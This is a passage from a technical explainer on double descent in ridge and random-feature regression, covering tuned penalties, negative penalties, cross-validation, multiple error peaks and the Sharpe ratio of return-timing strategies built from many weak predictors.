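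Erring on the side of too much shrinkage is safe in this respect. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a larger penalty than the tuned one keeps the curve monotone, and their proof works for any penalty above half of the tuned value. (In these results the penalty is nλ, so the tuned value is pσ²/r², which does not depend on n.)

### Larger models of a fixed problem

Nakkiran and colleagues study how model size affects test error on a fixed problem. The outcome depends on D independent normal inputs of equal variance, and the model uses a random p-dimensional projection of them, with p at most D. They prove that with the tuned ridge penalty, the expected test error never rises as p grows.

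The interlacing argument covers this case too. A projection of size p misses on average a share 1 − p/D of the signal, and the missing part m = r²(1 − p/D) acts as extra noise in the training data. At the tuned penalty the excess risk is the expected value of

sum over all D directions of 1/(e/(σ² + m) + D/r²),

where e = 0 for each of the D − p missing directions, which cost r²/D apiece. Enlarging the projection adds a column to the data matrix. No eigenvalue falls, and the noise σ² + m shrinks, so again no term can grow.

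With D = 1,000 and the numbers from the worked example, the tuned risk is 3.97 for a projection of size 100, 3.85 for 500 and 3.69 for all 1,000 inputs. The full model is the same as in the last row of the table above, where the risk had risen to 3.69. Here the risk falls with size because the problem always has 1,000 inputs and small models miss most of them, whereas in the table small models face an easier problem. Even the full model is only 8% better than predicting zero, since 100 observations are too few to estimate 1,000 equally important coefficients accurately.

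### A counterexample and what holds more generally

More training data can increase the expected test error of ridge regression even when the penalty is tuned. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a distribution with two inputs, only one of which is non-zero in any observation. With probability 0.98 it is the clean input, and the outcome is exactly 1. With probability 0.02 it is the noisy input, and the outcome is +20 or −20 at random. The best penalty is zero for the clean input and infinite for the noisy one, but ridge applies a single λ to both. The lowest expected test error is just under 8.157 with one training observation and above 8.179 with two. Of each total, 8 is noise that no model can predict. The second observation nearly doubles the chance that the noisy input appears in the training data, which raises the error more than the better estimate of the clean input's coefficient lowers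 it.

The example breaks the theorem's assumptions because its inputs are not normal and its noise depends on the input. For normal inputs with any covariance and constant noise, Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that more data never increases the error of tuned ridge. In one of their simulations, which had 30 inputs with two different variances, the unpenalised error peaked near 15 and 30 observations, while the tuned error kept falling as n grew. They also proved a weaker version, in which the tuned error never rises with n if the analyst knows the covariance matrix Σ and penalises β'Σ^(-1)β instead of the sum of squared coefficients.

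Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, settled the conjecture in the limit of large n and p at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, without assuming that the true relation is linear. The tuned ridge risk has no closed formula in general, so they studied it indirectly, by averaging the minimum-norm fits over all subsets of k observations. They proved that this average behaves like a ridge fit on the full data, with a larger penalty for a smaller k. In the worked example at p = 100, averaging over subsets of about 61 of the 100 observations is equivalent to ridge with the tuned λ = 0.25. For a fixed ratio of p to k, the risk of the averaged fit rises with p/n. The lowest risk over all choices of k, which equals the tuned ridge risk, therefore also rises with p/n.

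Patil and colleagues extend the result to test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The penalty must then be the best one for the test distribution, and the analyst may have no way to find that penalty.

### When a larger model is worse

The theorem about projections needs the signal to be spread evenly, so that every added dimension brings as much of it as the last. It does not cover Hastie and colleagues' example in which the early inputs matter more and the missing signal shrinks as r²(1 + γ)^(−a). With a = 2, their tuned risk has its minimum near γ = 1, and moves closer to 1 as the signal-to-noise ratio grows. For the worked example, their formula gives these best sizes:

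| a | Best p, no penalty (risk) | Best p, tuned (risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 600 (3.74) | about 140 (3.35) |
| 2 | about 300 (3.38) | about 95 (2.64) |
| 5 | about 40 (1.90) | about 55 (1.41) |

When a = 2, the best tuned model is almost exactly the size at which the unpenalised risk is infinite. Hastie and colleagues conclude that an analyst who generates features and tunes a ridge penalty should aim for about as many features as observations. That advice depends on a, since half as many features is better when a = 5.

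The reason is that ridge penalizes all coefficients equally, which is right when their expected sizes are the same. If the later inputs carry much less signal, the common penalty is too strong for the early coefficients and too weak for the late ones. Each extra input then adds little signal but about as much estimation noise as an important one. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) studies a penalty with a separate weight for each direction. In many settings the best weight is the inverse of the coefficient's expected squared size, so the least important coefficients are shrunk the most. If these sizes are known and the coefficients and noise are normal, this method is Bayes-optimal, and its average risk cannot rise as inputs are added because it can always ignore them. Adding inputs to ridge is therefore always beneficial only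 if the penalty matches how the signal is spread.

When the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, Hastie and colleagues find that the risk at the best penalty falls steadily as p grows, and that the unpenalised risk does the same once p exceeds the sample size.

### Penalties of zero or below

In this hidden-variable model, Hastie and colleagues also find that the best non-negative penalty for a very large model is zero. The formula λ* = σ²γ/r² does not apply here because the signal lies entirely in the high-variance directions.

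To see how the best penalty can vanish, or even turn negative, one needs the risk for inputs with unequal variances. Let v be the true variance along a direction and b the true coefficient there. Patil and colleagues give the hidden penalty as the solution of

τ = λ + (τ/n) · (sum of v/(v + τ)),

and the excess risk as (A + σ²T)/(1 − T), where A is the sum of vb²τ²/(v + τ)² and T is the sum of v²/(v + τ)², divided by n.

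In the earlier example with 20 hidden variables and 400 observations, the outcome has a signal of variance 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 2,000 inputs, where the hidden penalty τ was 4.2 without ridge, a small positive λ of about 1.2 reduces the test error slightly, from 0.0279 to 0.0269. With 20,000 inputs, τ is about 51 without ridge. Most of this comes from the noise in the inputs, which has variance 1 and adds about p/n = 50 to each diagonal entry of XX'/n, as a ridge penalty of 50 would. Such a strong signal needs less shrinkage than this, so a positive λ would increase the test error. The best λ is about −21, which lowers τ to about 28 and the test error from 0.0143 to 0.0131.

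A negative penalty is unusual but well defined here. Above the threshold, we can compute the ridge coefficients by inverting the n-by-n matrix XX'/n + λI. With 20,000 inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of XX'/n is around 37, so the matrix is still invertible at λ = −21. The resulting coefficients are larger than those of the minimum-norm fit and no longer reproduce the training outcomes exactly.

Dmitry Kobak and co-authors reported in 2020 that the best penalty on some real datasets was zero or negative. Wu and Xu worked out the theory the same year. When p exceeds n, the best penalty is negative if the noise is low and the large coefficients lie along high-variance directions, and positive if they lie along low-variance directions. When p is below n, it is never negative because there is no hidden shrinkage to undo. Patil and colleagues later found a broader condition for a negative optimum,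 which can hold even when half of the signal is in the lowest-variance direction, if the noise is small.

The best penalty can be negative even when p is less than n if the data change between training and use. Patil and colleagues give an example in which the true coefficients are twice as large in the test data as in the training data, so the forecasts should be larger than a fit to the training data would give. They also fitted ridge models to images of handwritten digits and removed some digits from the test set only. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s.

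These cases weaken the claim that tuning a positive penalty always beats an exact fit, but they occur only when the signal is strong in the right directions. When the signal is weak, the unpenalised fit usually shrinks too little and the best λ is positive.

### Choosing the penalty from the data

The formula for λ* contains σ² and r², which analysts do not know, so they usually choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they fit the model n times, each time leaving out one observation and forecasting it, and then pick the λ with the lowest average squared error. Ridge regression needs only one fit per λ, because the leave-one-out error for observation i equals its training error divided by 1 − h, where h is the change in the fitted value for observation i when its own outcome rises by 1. For example, if an observation has a training error of 0.5 and h = 0.8, the model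 fitted without it would have an error of 2.5 on that observation.

When a model fits the training data exactly, every training error is zero and every leverage h is 1, so the leave-one-out shortcut, error/(1 − h), becomes 0/0. Hastie and colleagues derive a version that works for the minimum-norm exact fit, in which the i-th leave-one-out error is the i-th entry of (XX')^(-1)y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (XX')^(-1). An analyst can therefore use leave-one-out error to compare the exact fit with penalised ones.

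They prove that for independent inputs of equal variance and randomly drawn coefficients, the penalty that minimises the leave-one-out error gives the same limiting risk as λ*, provided the search covers a range of positive penalties containing λ*. With a large sample, one can therefore approach the risks in the table's tuned column without knowing σ² or r². In a simulation with only 100 observations, 54 inputs and a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.3, Hastie found that leave-one-out gave a reasonable penalty but not the best one.

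The guarantee requires training and test observations to come from the same distribution. Patil and colleagues show that if the true coefficients are random with equal expected squares, λ* stays at γ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, however the test inputs are distributed. Otherwise the best penalty depends on the test distribution, and cross-validation on the training data can fail to find it.

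*Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) proposes another criterion, which chooses the λ whose model gives the shortest encoding of the training outcomes. In their experiments it was competitive with cross-validation and sometimes better when data were scarce. They suggest that double descent may result from using a poor estimator, which is consistent with the results for tuned ridge above.

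### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent from zero coefficients ends at the minimum-norm fit, but an analyst can stop it early. With step size t and sample variance s, each step closes a fraction ts of the remaining gap to the least-squares coefficient. The share fitted after k steps is therefore 1 − (1 − ts)^k, or about 1 − e^(−stk) for small steps. Ridge fits the share s/(s + λ). If λ = 1/(tk), both shares are close to stk when s is small and close to 1 when s is large, and they never differ by more than about 0.2. So tk works like the inverse of a penalty. Hastie and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Alnur Ali and co-authors of a tight link between early stopping and ridge.

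In the worked example at p = n = 100, 25 gradient descent steps of size 0.1 reduce the excess risk to about 1.60, close to the best that early stopping can achieve and slightly above the 1.56 of tuned ridge. By then, gradient descent has barely begun to fit the directions with tiny sample variances. After 1,000 steps it is fitting them, along with their noise, and the risk is about 6.3 and still climbing. Weight decay, the form of ridge penalty used in neural networks, limits the fit in these directions throughout training instead of relying on early stopping.

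## Theory of random-feature models and of curves with several peaks

In the linear models above, every parameter belongs to one input, so a larger model also needs more inputs, and the problem itself often changes along the curve. Random features break that link. A random-feature model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer is random and stays fixed, while ridge regression fits the second layer. Its forecast for a case with d raw inputs x is

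a₁·g(w₁'x/√d) + … + aₚ·g(wₚ'x/√d).

Each w is a list of d weights that the analyst draws once at random. The activation g is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Only the p coefficients a₁ to aₚ depend on the training outcomes, so fitting the model is a linear regression on p constructed inputs, and the interpolation threshold is again at p = n.

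Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed the method in 2007 to approximate kernel regression with less computation. In their random Fourier version, each random projection w'x supplies two features, its cosine and its sine, so 500 projections of ten inputs give 1,000 features. The Fourier-series model of Xu and colleagues is a related one-dimensional model.

Since d stays put while p varies, one can hold the problem fixed and see what a larger model does to it.

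### The exact curve

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the whole error curve for such a model. Their inputs lie uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions. The outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², and it may also include a random nonlinear function of variance m. The theory lets p, n and d grow together while p/d and n/d, and therefore p/n, stay fixed.

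For a standard normal input z, the output g(z) splits into a constant, a multiple c₁ of z, and a remainder of variance c₂² that is uncorrelated with z. For the ReLU, c₁² is 0.25 and c₂² about 0.091. Mei and Montanari show that the test error in the limit is the same as if the remainder were independent noise. Each feature is then a noisy view of the d raw inputs, much like the noisy measurements of hidden variables in the linear theory. The excess risk is

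r²B + (σ² + m)V + m,

where r² is the variance of the linear part of the outcome, and B and V depend only on the ratios, the penalty and the activation function. The model learns nothing of the nonlinear part, which adds m to the error and also acts as extra training noise, as missing inputs did in the linear model.

The table shows values of their formula for ReLU features and a purely linear outcome, with d = 50 raw inputs and the parameters from the earlier worked example (n = 100, r² = 4, σ² = 1). The bias and variance columns are for the unpenalized fit.

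| Features p | Bias | Variance | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.66 | 0.25 | 3.91 | 3.41 |
| 50 | 3.58 | 1.00 | 4.58 | 2.73 |
| 90 | 10.24 | 9.00 | 19.24 | 2.16 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 2.06 |
| 110 | 9.43 | 10.42 | 19.85 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 2.63 | 1.51 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
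| no limit | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Without a penalty, the risk dips slightly below 4 (the risk of predicting zero), blows up at p = n, and then keeps falling as p grows. Mei and Montanari prove that both bias and variance decrease throughout p > n. In the linear model with independent inputs, the bias rose in that range, and the risk was still 3.71 with 1,000 parameters.

The bias also diverges at p = n, unlike in the linear model. The p features cannot reproduce the linear function exactly, because each contains a nonlinear remainder. The part of the function they miss acts like noise in the training data, and the fit magnifies it near the threshold. The peak therefore appears even when the outcomes contain no noise. Mei and Montanari confirmed this in simulations with n/d = 3, where the average errors over 20 runs closely followed the theoretical curve.

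With the tuned penalty, the risk keeps falling as the number of features grows, with no peak at 100 features. Mei and Montanari found this pattern by evaluating their formula and did not prove it as a separate theorem. A fixed penalty again lowers the peak but does not remove it.

### The limit of very many features

Take two cases, x and x*, multiply their values of each feature, and average the products over all p features. As p grows, the average settles on a fixed number K(x, x*), which measures how similar the two cases are. K is the kernel. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, show that ridge regression on the features then turns into kernel ridge regression, with the forecast

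k(x)'(K + λI)^(-1) y.

Here K is the n-by-n table of similarities between training cases, and k(x) lists the similarities between the new case and each of them. The forecast is a weighted sum of the n training outcomes, and the individual features have dropped out. For the Fourier version with standard normal weights, cos·cos + sin·sin equals the cosine of w'(x − x*), and its average is e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the two cases. A training case at distance 1 has similarity 0.61 and one at distance 3 only 0.011. (The economist Stefan Nagel interprets very large models of stock returns in this way.)

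The kernel also explains why the widest model in the table is the best. In Mei and Montanari's limit, K is a constant plus c₁² times the inner product of the raw inputs (divided by d), with an extra c₂² on the diagonal because the remainders of the features average out between different cases but not between a case and itself. As in the hidden-variable model, the extra c₂² acts as a ridge penalty, so the unpenalised wide model is a ridge regression on the 50 raw inputs. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularization. In the units of the previous section, the hidden penalty is about 0.18, not far from the tuned value of 0.125 for 50 inputs, and the wide model's risk is 0.72, against 0.70 for the tuned regression. So the wide model again does well by approximating a small regression, which in this case the analyst could have run directly.

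This also determines when an explicit penalty is useful. The best total amount on the diagonal is c₁² divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, and c₂² is already there. If the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds c₁²/c₂², this hidden penalty is too strong by itself, and the best choice is λ = 0. Mei and Montanari's expression for this critical ratio looks more complicated but simplifies to c₁²/c₂², about 2.75 for the ReLU. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is 4, so a very wide model needs no explicit penalty. At a ratio of 1, an explicit penalty would need to add 0.16 to the existing 0.09.

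Misiakiewicz and Montanari also ask how many features are enough to reach the kernel limit, in cases where p and n are far apart. If p is much smaller than n, the number of features limits the error, and if p is much larger, the number of observations does. A model with p somewhat above n (formally, n raised to a power just over 1) already does as well as one with infinitely many features. What it can learn depends on how n compares with powers of d, the number of inputs. With n well between d and d², it learns the linear part of the true function, and with n well between d² and d³, it learns the quadratic part too. For 100 inputs, 1,000 observations are enough only for a linear function, and a quadratic one takes something like 100,000.

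### A linear and a nonlinear peak

The formulas so far give one peak as the model grows. A second peak can appear when p is fixed and the sample grows. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) call the peak at n = d the linear peak and the peak at n = p the nonlinear peak.

Both peaks arise because each feature has a linear part and a remainder. The linear parts of the p features are all combinations of the same d inputs, so they span only d directions, however large p is. When n = d, the data barely determine the coefficients along these directions, as in ordinary regression at its threshold. The remainders span all p directions, so the data barely determine their coefficients only when n = p. At n = d, the remainders also raise the small eigenvalues of the linear part. This is the hidden penalty again, and it turns what would be an infinite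 peak into a finite, rounded one.

The soft, linear peak is easy to miss because it appears when the noise is strong and the activation function is nearly linear. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2 and ten times as many features as inputs, d'Ascoli and colleagues compared activation functions by the share of their output that is linear. This share is 0 for the absolute value, 0.5 for the ReLU, about 0.92 for tanh (an S-shaped function) and 1 for a linear function. The larger the share, the higher the linear peak and the lower the nonlinear one. The linear peak comes only from fitting noise in the outcomes, so it vanishes without noise. The nonlinear peak remains because the forecast also depends heavily on the random draw of features.

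d'Ascoli and colleagues then tried two remedies, on random features and on small trained networks with 196 inputs. Averaging ten models with separate random draws shrank the nonlinear peak and hardly touched the linear one. So did a penalty, which they raised from 0.00001 to 0.001 for the random features. They conclude that a penalty cannot remove the linear peak because the nonlinearity already regularizes it.

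That conclusion seems too strong, since the penalties were tiny compared with the hidden one. For ReLU features the hidden penalty is 0.091, and adding 0.001 changes it by about 1%. By the linear ridge formula from the previous section, a very wide model with r² = 1, σ² = 5 and n = d has an excess risk of 2.48 with no added penalty, 2.46 with an added penalty of 0.001, and 0.85 with the tuned penalty of about 1.16. Since the wide model is a ridge regression on d inputs, the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues applies to it, and tuning the penalty at every sample size removes the linear peak too.

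In the trained networks, the linear peak appeared early in training and stayed, while the nonlinear peak took far more steps to form because gradient descent is slow to fit directions with tiny eigenvalues.

Two peaks can also appear as the model grows, if the features come in blocks of very different sizes. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite work by Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington on a two-layer network where both layers contribute features, and where one block grows in proportion to d and the other in proportion to d².

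### Peaks from zeros in the data

In *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (July 2026) locate the peaks of plain linear regression when some observations do not vary at all along some directions. They assume normally distributed data in which the observations' covariance matrices may differ but share the same axes, and they let the penalty shrink toward zero as the data grow.

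In one simulation, Huang and colleagues use two groups with n/2 observations each. Suppose n is 200. Of the p directions, 45% vary only in group 1, 10% vary only in group 2, 10% vary in both, and the rest vary in neither. The theory predicts peaks at p = 222 and p = 500, but none at p = 200. At p = 222, 100 directions vary only in group 1, which has 100 observations to estimate them from. At p = 500, 225 directions vary only in group 1, more than enough to fit its 100 outcomes exactly, so group 1 no longer helps estimate the shared directions. That leaves only group 2's 100 observations to estimate the 100 directions that vary in that group. If the share of directions that vary only in group 2 rises to 35% or more, the two peaks merge. The simulated errors peaked where the theory predicted, including when Huang and colleagues replaced the normal data with a heavy-tailed distribution that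 their theorem does not cover.

The general rule pairs observations with directions in which they vary, using each observation and each direction at most once and making as many pairs as possible. In the limit, the fit is biased only along directions that some such pairing leaves out. Once these directions and every observation that varies along them are set aside, a peak occurs when some set of the remaining directions has exactly as many remaining observations as it needs to pair each direction.

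If every observation varies in every direction, only the ordinary peak at p = n remains, however much the variances differ. Huang and colleagues prove this for covariances with shared axes. They conjecture it for other cases, and a simulation with three differently rotated groups of 50 observations supports the conjecture.

Generated data can come close to having exactly zero variance in some directions. Huang and colleagues pooled 9,920 real gene-expression profiles with 9,920 profiles from a neural network trained to imitate them. That network's last hidden layer has 1,024 units, so its output can vary in at most 1,024 directions. With 6,144 inputs and simulated outcomes, the test error had two peaks. Extra peaks also appeared when they enlarged a sample of 100 observations with five shuffled copies of each. They leave open what happens when the variances are very small but not zero, which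 is probably more common.

A fixed positive penalty smooths these peaks too, because it caps the noise along each sample direction even where the directions become barely determined. It is less clear whether one tuned penalty also makes the error fall steadily, because the theorems on tuned ridge assume that all observations come from a single regular distribution. The two-input counterexample of Nakkiran and colleagues had zeros of this sort, although it also needed noise that differed between the inputs.

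### Unequal variances and trained features

Dabo and Bigot (2026), in *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data*, derive the test error of random-feature ridge regression when the input variances differ between observations. They simulated normal data using the variances of the 784 pixels for each of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. With 300 observations and the cube as activation function, the formula closely matched the simulated errors. The error again peaked where the number of features was about equal to the number of observations, and the peak grew sharper as they reduced the penalty. The simulated pixels are independent, unlike those in real images, and the true relation is linear.

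Fixed features are a bigger restriction, because real networks learn theirs. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) studies a network whose first layer is trained. Each of its h hidden units squares a weighted sum of the d inputs, and the network adds up the results, so it has p = d·h parameters. Such a network is a linear regression on all products of two inputs, except that its d-by-d table of coefficients can have at most h non-zero eigenvalues, none of them negative. The usual penalty on squared weights becomes a penalty on the sum of those eigenvalues. In the true table, the eigenvalues fall off as 1/i^s, with s above 1/2.

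With a weak penalty, noisy outcomes and n between d and d², the test error passes through four stages as the network widens:

- it falls as h^(1−2s), because each new unit picks up the next strongest part of the truth;
- it rises in proportion to p/n, because the extra units fit noise;
- past p ≈ n, where the network can fit the training data exactly, it falls in proportion to n/p;
- it levels off.

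Far from the threshold, the variance of least squares follows the same two rates, p/n below it and n/p above it, so training the features does not remove the peak. Once the suitably scaled penalty exceeds about √n/d, the second and third stages disappear, and the error falls and then levels off. A penalty at that boundary gives the best possible rate for every sufficiently wide network.

With a weak penalty, a network of the right small width reaches the same rate, as does a full-width network pruned after training. For d = 400, n = 40,000 and s = 1.25, and leaving out constant factors, the best width is about 6 units and the error peaks near 100 units. The error is of order 0.06 at the best width and 0.6 on the final plateau. Here the second descent never brings the error back down to its level at the best width, whereas with random features the widest model was the best.

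Girardin and colleagues obtained these rates with a method from statistical physics that does not yet give a rigorous proof for narrow networks. Their training runs with 400 inputs agree well with its predictions. They do not expect the exact exponents to carry over to deep networks.

All of these exact results assume squared loss, so they give little direct information about classifiers trained on other losses. They also describe limits in which the dimensions are large, though the simulations with 100 inputs suggest that this matters less than it might seem. The assumptions about the inputs are a more serious limitation. When d'Ascoli and colleagues replaced their normally distributed inputs with small MNIST images, they found both random-feature peaks in the same places. But when they trained whole networks on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the linear peak gave way to a broad region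 of overfitting below n = d. Random-feature models with n proportional to d also learn only the linear part of the true function, so the steady fall in the table is evidence about shrinkage and not about a large model's ability to learn nonlinear relations.

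## Theory of the Sharpe ratio: from double ascent to steady ascent

The exact results so far concern forecast error. Kelly and colleagues worked out the corresponding curve for the Sharpe ratio of a strategy that times a single asset.

### One asset and many weak predictors

In the model, next month's excess return on the asset is a weighted sum of many predictors plus noise with variance 1. The true coefficients are random, with mean zero and equal expected squares, and their squares add up to b*, so each predictor contributes very little. The predictors also have mean zero, and their average variance is ψ. The asset's mean excess return is therefore zero, so buying and holding it has a Sharpe ratio of zero, and any positive ratio comes from timing.

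With a position equal to the forecast, two quantities determine how well the strategy does: E, its expected return, and L, its expected squared position, which Kelly and colleagues call leverage. The Sharpe ratio is

SR = E/√V, where V = 2E² + (1 + b*ψ)L.

V is the average squared return of the strategy. The factor 1 + b*ψ is the average squared return of the asset. If positions and returns were unrelated, V would equal (1 + b*ψ)L. The term 2E² appears because large positions tend to coincide with large moves.

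An investor who knew the true coefficients would have E = L = b*ψ and a Sharpe ratio of 1/√(3 + 1/(b*ψ)), which is 0.354 per month when b*ψ = 0.2. An investor who has to estimate the coefficients has a lower Sharpe ratio, but E is still positive for any ridge penalty, including zero, because the fitted coefficients point on average in the direction of the true ones. These formulas describe the limit where n and p grow together, in which E and L are the same for every training sample.

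### Why R² and the Sharpe ratio diverge

Finance researchers usually report forecast accuracy as an out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the forecast's mean squared error divided by that of always predicting zero. In this model,

R² = (2E − L)/(1 + b*ψ).

Profitable forecasts raise R² and large positions lower it. R² turns negative once L exceeds 2E, even though the strategy makes money on average.

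Multiplying every forecast by k leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, as before, but it turns E into kE and L into k²L, which changes R². The best choice for R² is k = E/L, which gives R² = E²/((1 + b*ψ)L). This is the squared correlation between forecast and return. Writing C for it, the Sharpe ratio is

SR = 1/√(2 + 1/C),

which is nearly equal to the correlation itself when C is small. So in this model the Sharpe ratio measures how well the forecasts line up with returns, while R² also depends on whether they have the right size. In a revised version of their paper, Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work by David Rapach and co-authors that splits squared error in the same way, and argue that only the scale-free part matters for trading.

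This argument holds for a constant k. In practice, an investor refits the model every month on a short window, and the typical size of the forecasts can change between windows. Those changes do not cancel, because they put more money behind some months' forecasts than others. They don't occur in the theory, where every training sample gives the same L.

### The curve without a penalty

Take b* = 0.2, predictors with variance 1, and a true model with ten times as many predictors as there are observations. The analyst uses only some of them, so the size ratio γ runs up to 10 and the model includes a share q = γ/10 of the predictors. The missing signal, m = 0.2(1 − q), again acts as extra training noise. Without a penalty, the formulas are

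- for γ below 1: E = 0.2q and L = E + (1 + m)γ/(1 − γ)
- for γ above 1: E = 0.02 and L = E + (1 + m)/(γ − 1)

| Size ratio γ | Expected return E | Volatility √V | R² | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 1.20 | −0.98 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 3.58 | −8.85 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.020 | infinite | minus infinity | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.020 | 3.76 | −9.80 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 1.19 | −0.95 | 0.017 |
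| 5 | 0.020 | 0.60 | −0.21 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.050 |

The Sharpe ratio rises to a low peak of about 0.008 near γ = 0.5, drops to zero at the threshold, and then climbs to six times that peak, a pattern called double ascent.

The expected return rises only up to the threshold. Beyond it, a larger model includes more of the signal, in proportion to γ, but the minimum-norm fit recovers only a fraction 1/γ of what it includes. These two effects cancel exactly, so the second ascent comes entirely from falling volatility, as the fitted coefficients and the positions get smaller.

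R² is negative in every row. At γ = 10 it is −7.6%, but multiplying all forecasts by 0.15 would raise it to +0.25% and leave the Sharpe ratio at 0.050.

The gains are small in absolute terms. A monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.050 is about 0.17 per year, one seventh of the Sharpe ratio of an investor who knew the coefficients. The example also assumes a strong signal. With b* = 0.2, the true model explains 17% of the variance of returns. According to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, monthly forecasts from macroeconomic predictors mostly have an R² below 5%. With b* = 0.05, the true model explains just under 5%, and the Sharpe ratio at γ = 10 falls to 0.014.

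### The curve with a tuned penalty

The best penalty in this example is λ* = 60 − γ, which follows from the same rule as before with the missing signal counted as noise. It maximises both R² and the Sharpe ratio.

| Size ratio γ | Tuned λ* | Expected return E | Sharpe ratio, tuned | Sharpe ratio, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.5 | 0.00016 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 59 | 0.00033 | 0.017 | 0 |
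| 2 | 58 | 0.00066 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 55 | 0.0016 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.0033 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

The dip at γ = 1 is gone, and the curve rises steadily. At the tuned penalty, L equals E, so R² is positive at every size, though it reaches only 0.27% at γ = 10.

The tuned Sharpe ratio grows with the square root of the number of predictors. The hidden penalty τ combines the explicit penalty with the shrinkage that comes from model size, and it is close to 60 in every row. Each included coefficient therefore shrinks to about 1/61 of its true value, whatever the size of the model, and E grows in proportion to the number of predictors. The Sharpe ratio is about √(E/1.2), so doubling the number of predictors raises it by about 41%.

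Shrinkage matters little for the largest model, even though its tuned penalty is 50. The Sharpe ratio depends on how strongly the fit favours some directions of the training data over others. The minimum-norm fit divides by the sample variance along each direction. At γ = 10, the non-zero sample variances run from 4.7 to 17.3, so the divisors differ by a factor of at most 3.7. At γ = 2 they run from 0.17 to 5.8, a factor of 34, and at the threshold the factor is unbounded. Adding about 50 to every divisor makes them nearly equal, which helps a great deal near the threshold but only slightly at γ = 10.

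Too much shrinkage barely lowers the Sharpe ratio here. As the penalty goes to infinity, the forecasts and R² go to zero, but at γ = 10 the Sharpe ratio falls only from 0.0522 with the tuned penalty to 0.0521. In that limit, the forecast is proportional to an average of past returns, with each return weighted by how similar that month's predictors were to today's, so the strategy requires no matrix inversion.

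The penalty reduces the expected return, from 0.020 to 0.0033 at γ = 10. Kelly and colleagues note that an investor who did not care about risk would therefore always prefer no penalty. An investor who cares about the Sharpe ratio can make up for the lower return by scaling up the positions.

### When the model contains every relevant predictor

The results above hold the true model fixed and let the fitted model include more of its predictors. Kelly and colleagues also treat the correctly specified case, where the fitted model always contains every relevant predictor and the true model grows with it. The total signal stays at 0.2 but is spread over more and more predictors.

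| Size ratio γ of the true and fitted model | Sharpe ratio, no penalty | Sharpe ratio, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.297 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0.068 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.052 |

Small models now perform best. Without a penalty, the Sharpe ratio still partly recovers past the threshold, with a local peak near γ = 2, but it stays far below that of a small model. With the tuned penalty, it falls throughout as γ increases.

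The last row is the same as before, because the two cases coincide at γ = 10. Small models do better here because, as with forecast error, they contain the whole signal. In the fixed problem, a model with γ = 0.5 contains only 5% of the signal. So the case for large models depends on small ones leaving out much of the signal. Kelly and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since analysts rarely have every relevant variable, let alone the right functional form.

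### Theorem 7 and its assumptions

Theorem 7 in the July 2022 version of the paper, titled "Virtue of Complexity", gives the general result for the fixed problem. With the best penalty at each size, both R² and the Sharpe ratio strictly increase as the model includes a larger share of the true predictors, with diminishing gains. Kelly and colleagues conclude that an analyst should "always use the largest approximating model" that she can compute. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) contrast this with Box and Jenkins's textbook advice to use as few parameters as possible in *The Virtue of Complexity*, the slides for a talk on the paper.

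The theorem depends on the assumptions of the model, and some of them matter a lot.

**The signal is spread evenly.** No predictor is more important than another on average, so the order in which the analyst adds them does not matter. Suppose instead that 5% of the predictors carry half of the signal and the analyst adds those first. At γ = 0.5, the tuned Sharpe ratio is then 0.108, about twice the full model's 0.052. Hastie and colleagues similarly found that a larger tuned model can have a higher error.

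Kelly and colleagues admit that commonly used return predictors would not satisfy this assumption, but argue that random features satisfy it by construction. This argument seems incomplete. Drawing the features at random ensures that no feature matters more than another before the draw, but the assumption also requires that the coefficients have no tendency to line up with the high-variance directions of the features. Whether they do depends on the function that generates returns. If that function is smooth, for example, the slowly varying features should matter more. Kelly and colleagues leave the case of a signal concentrated in the high-variance directions to future work.

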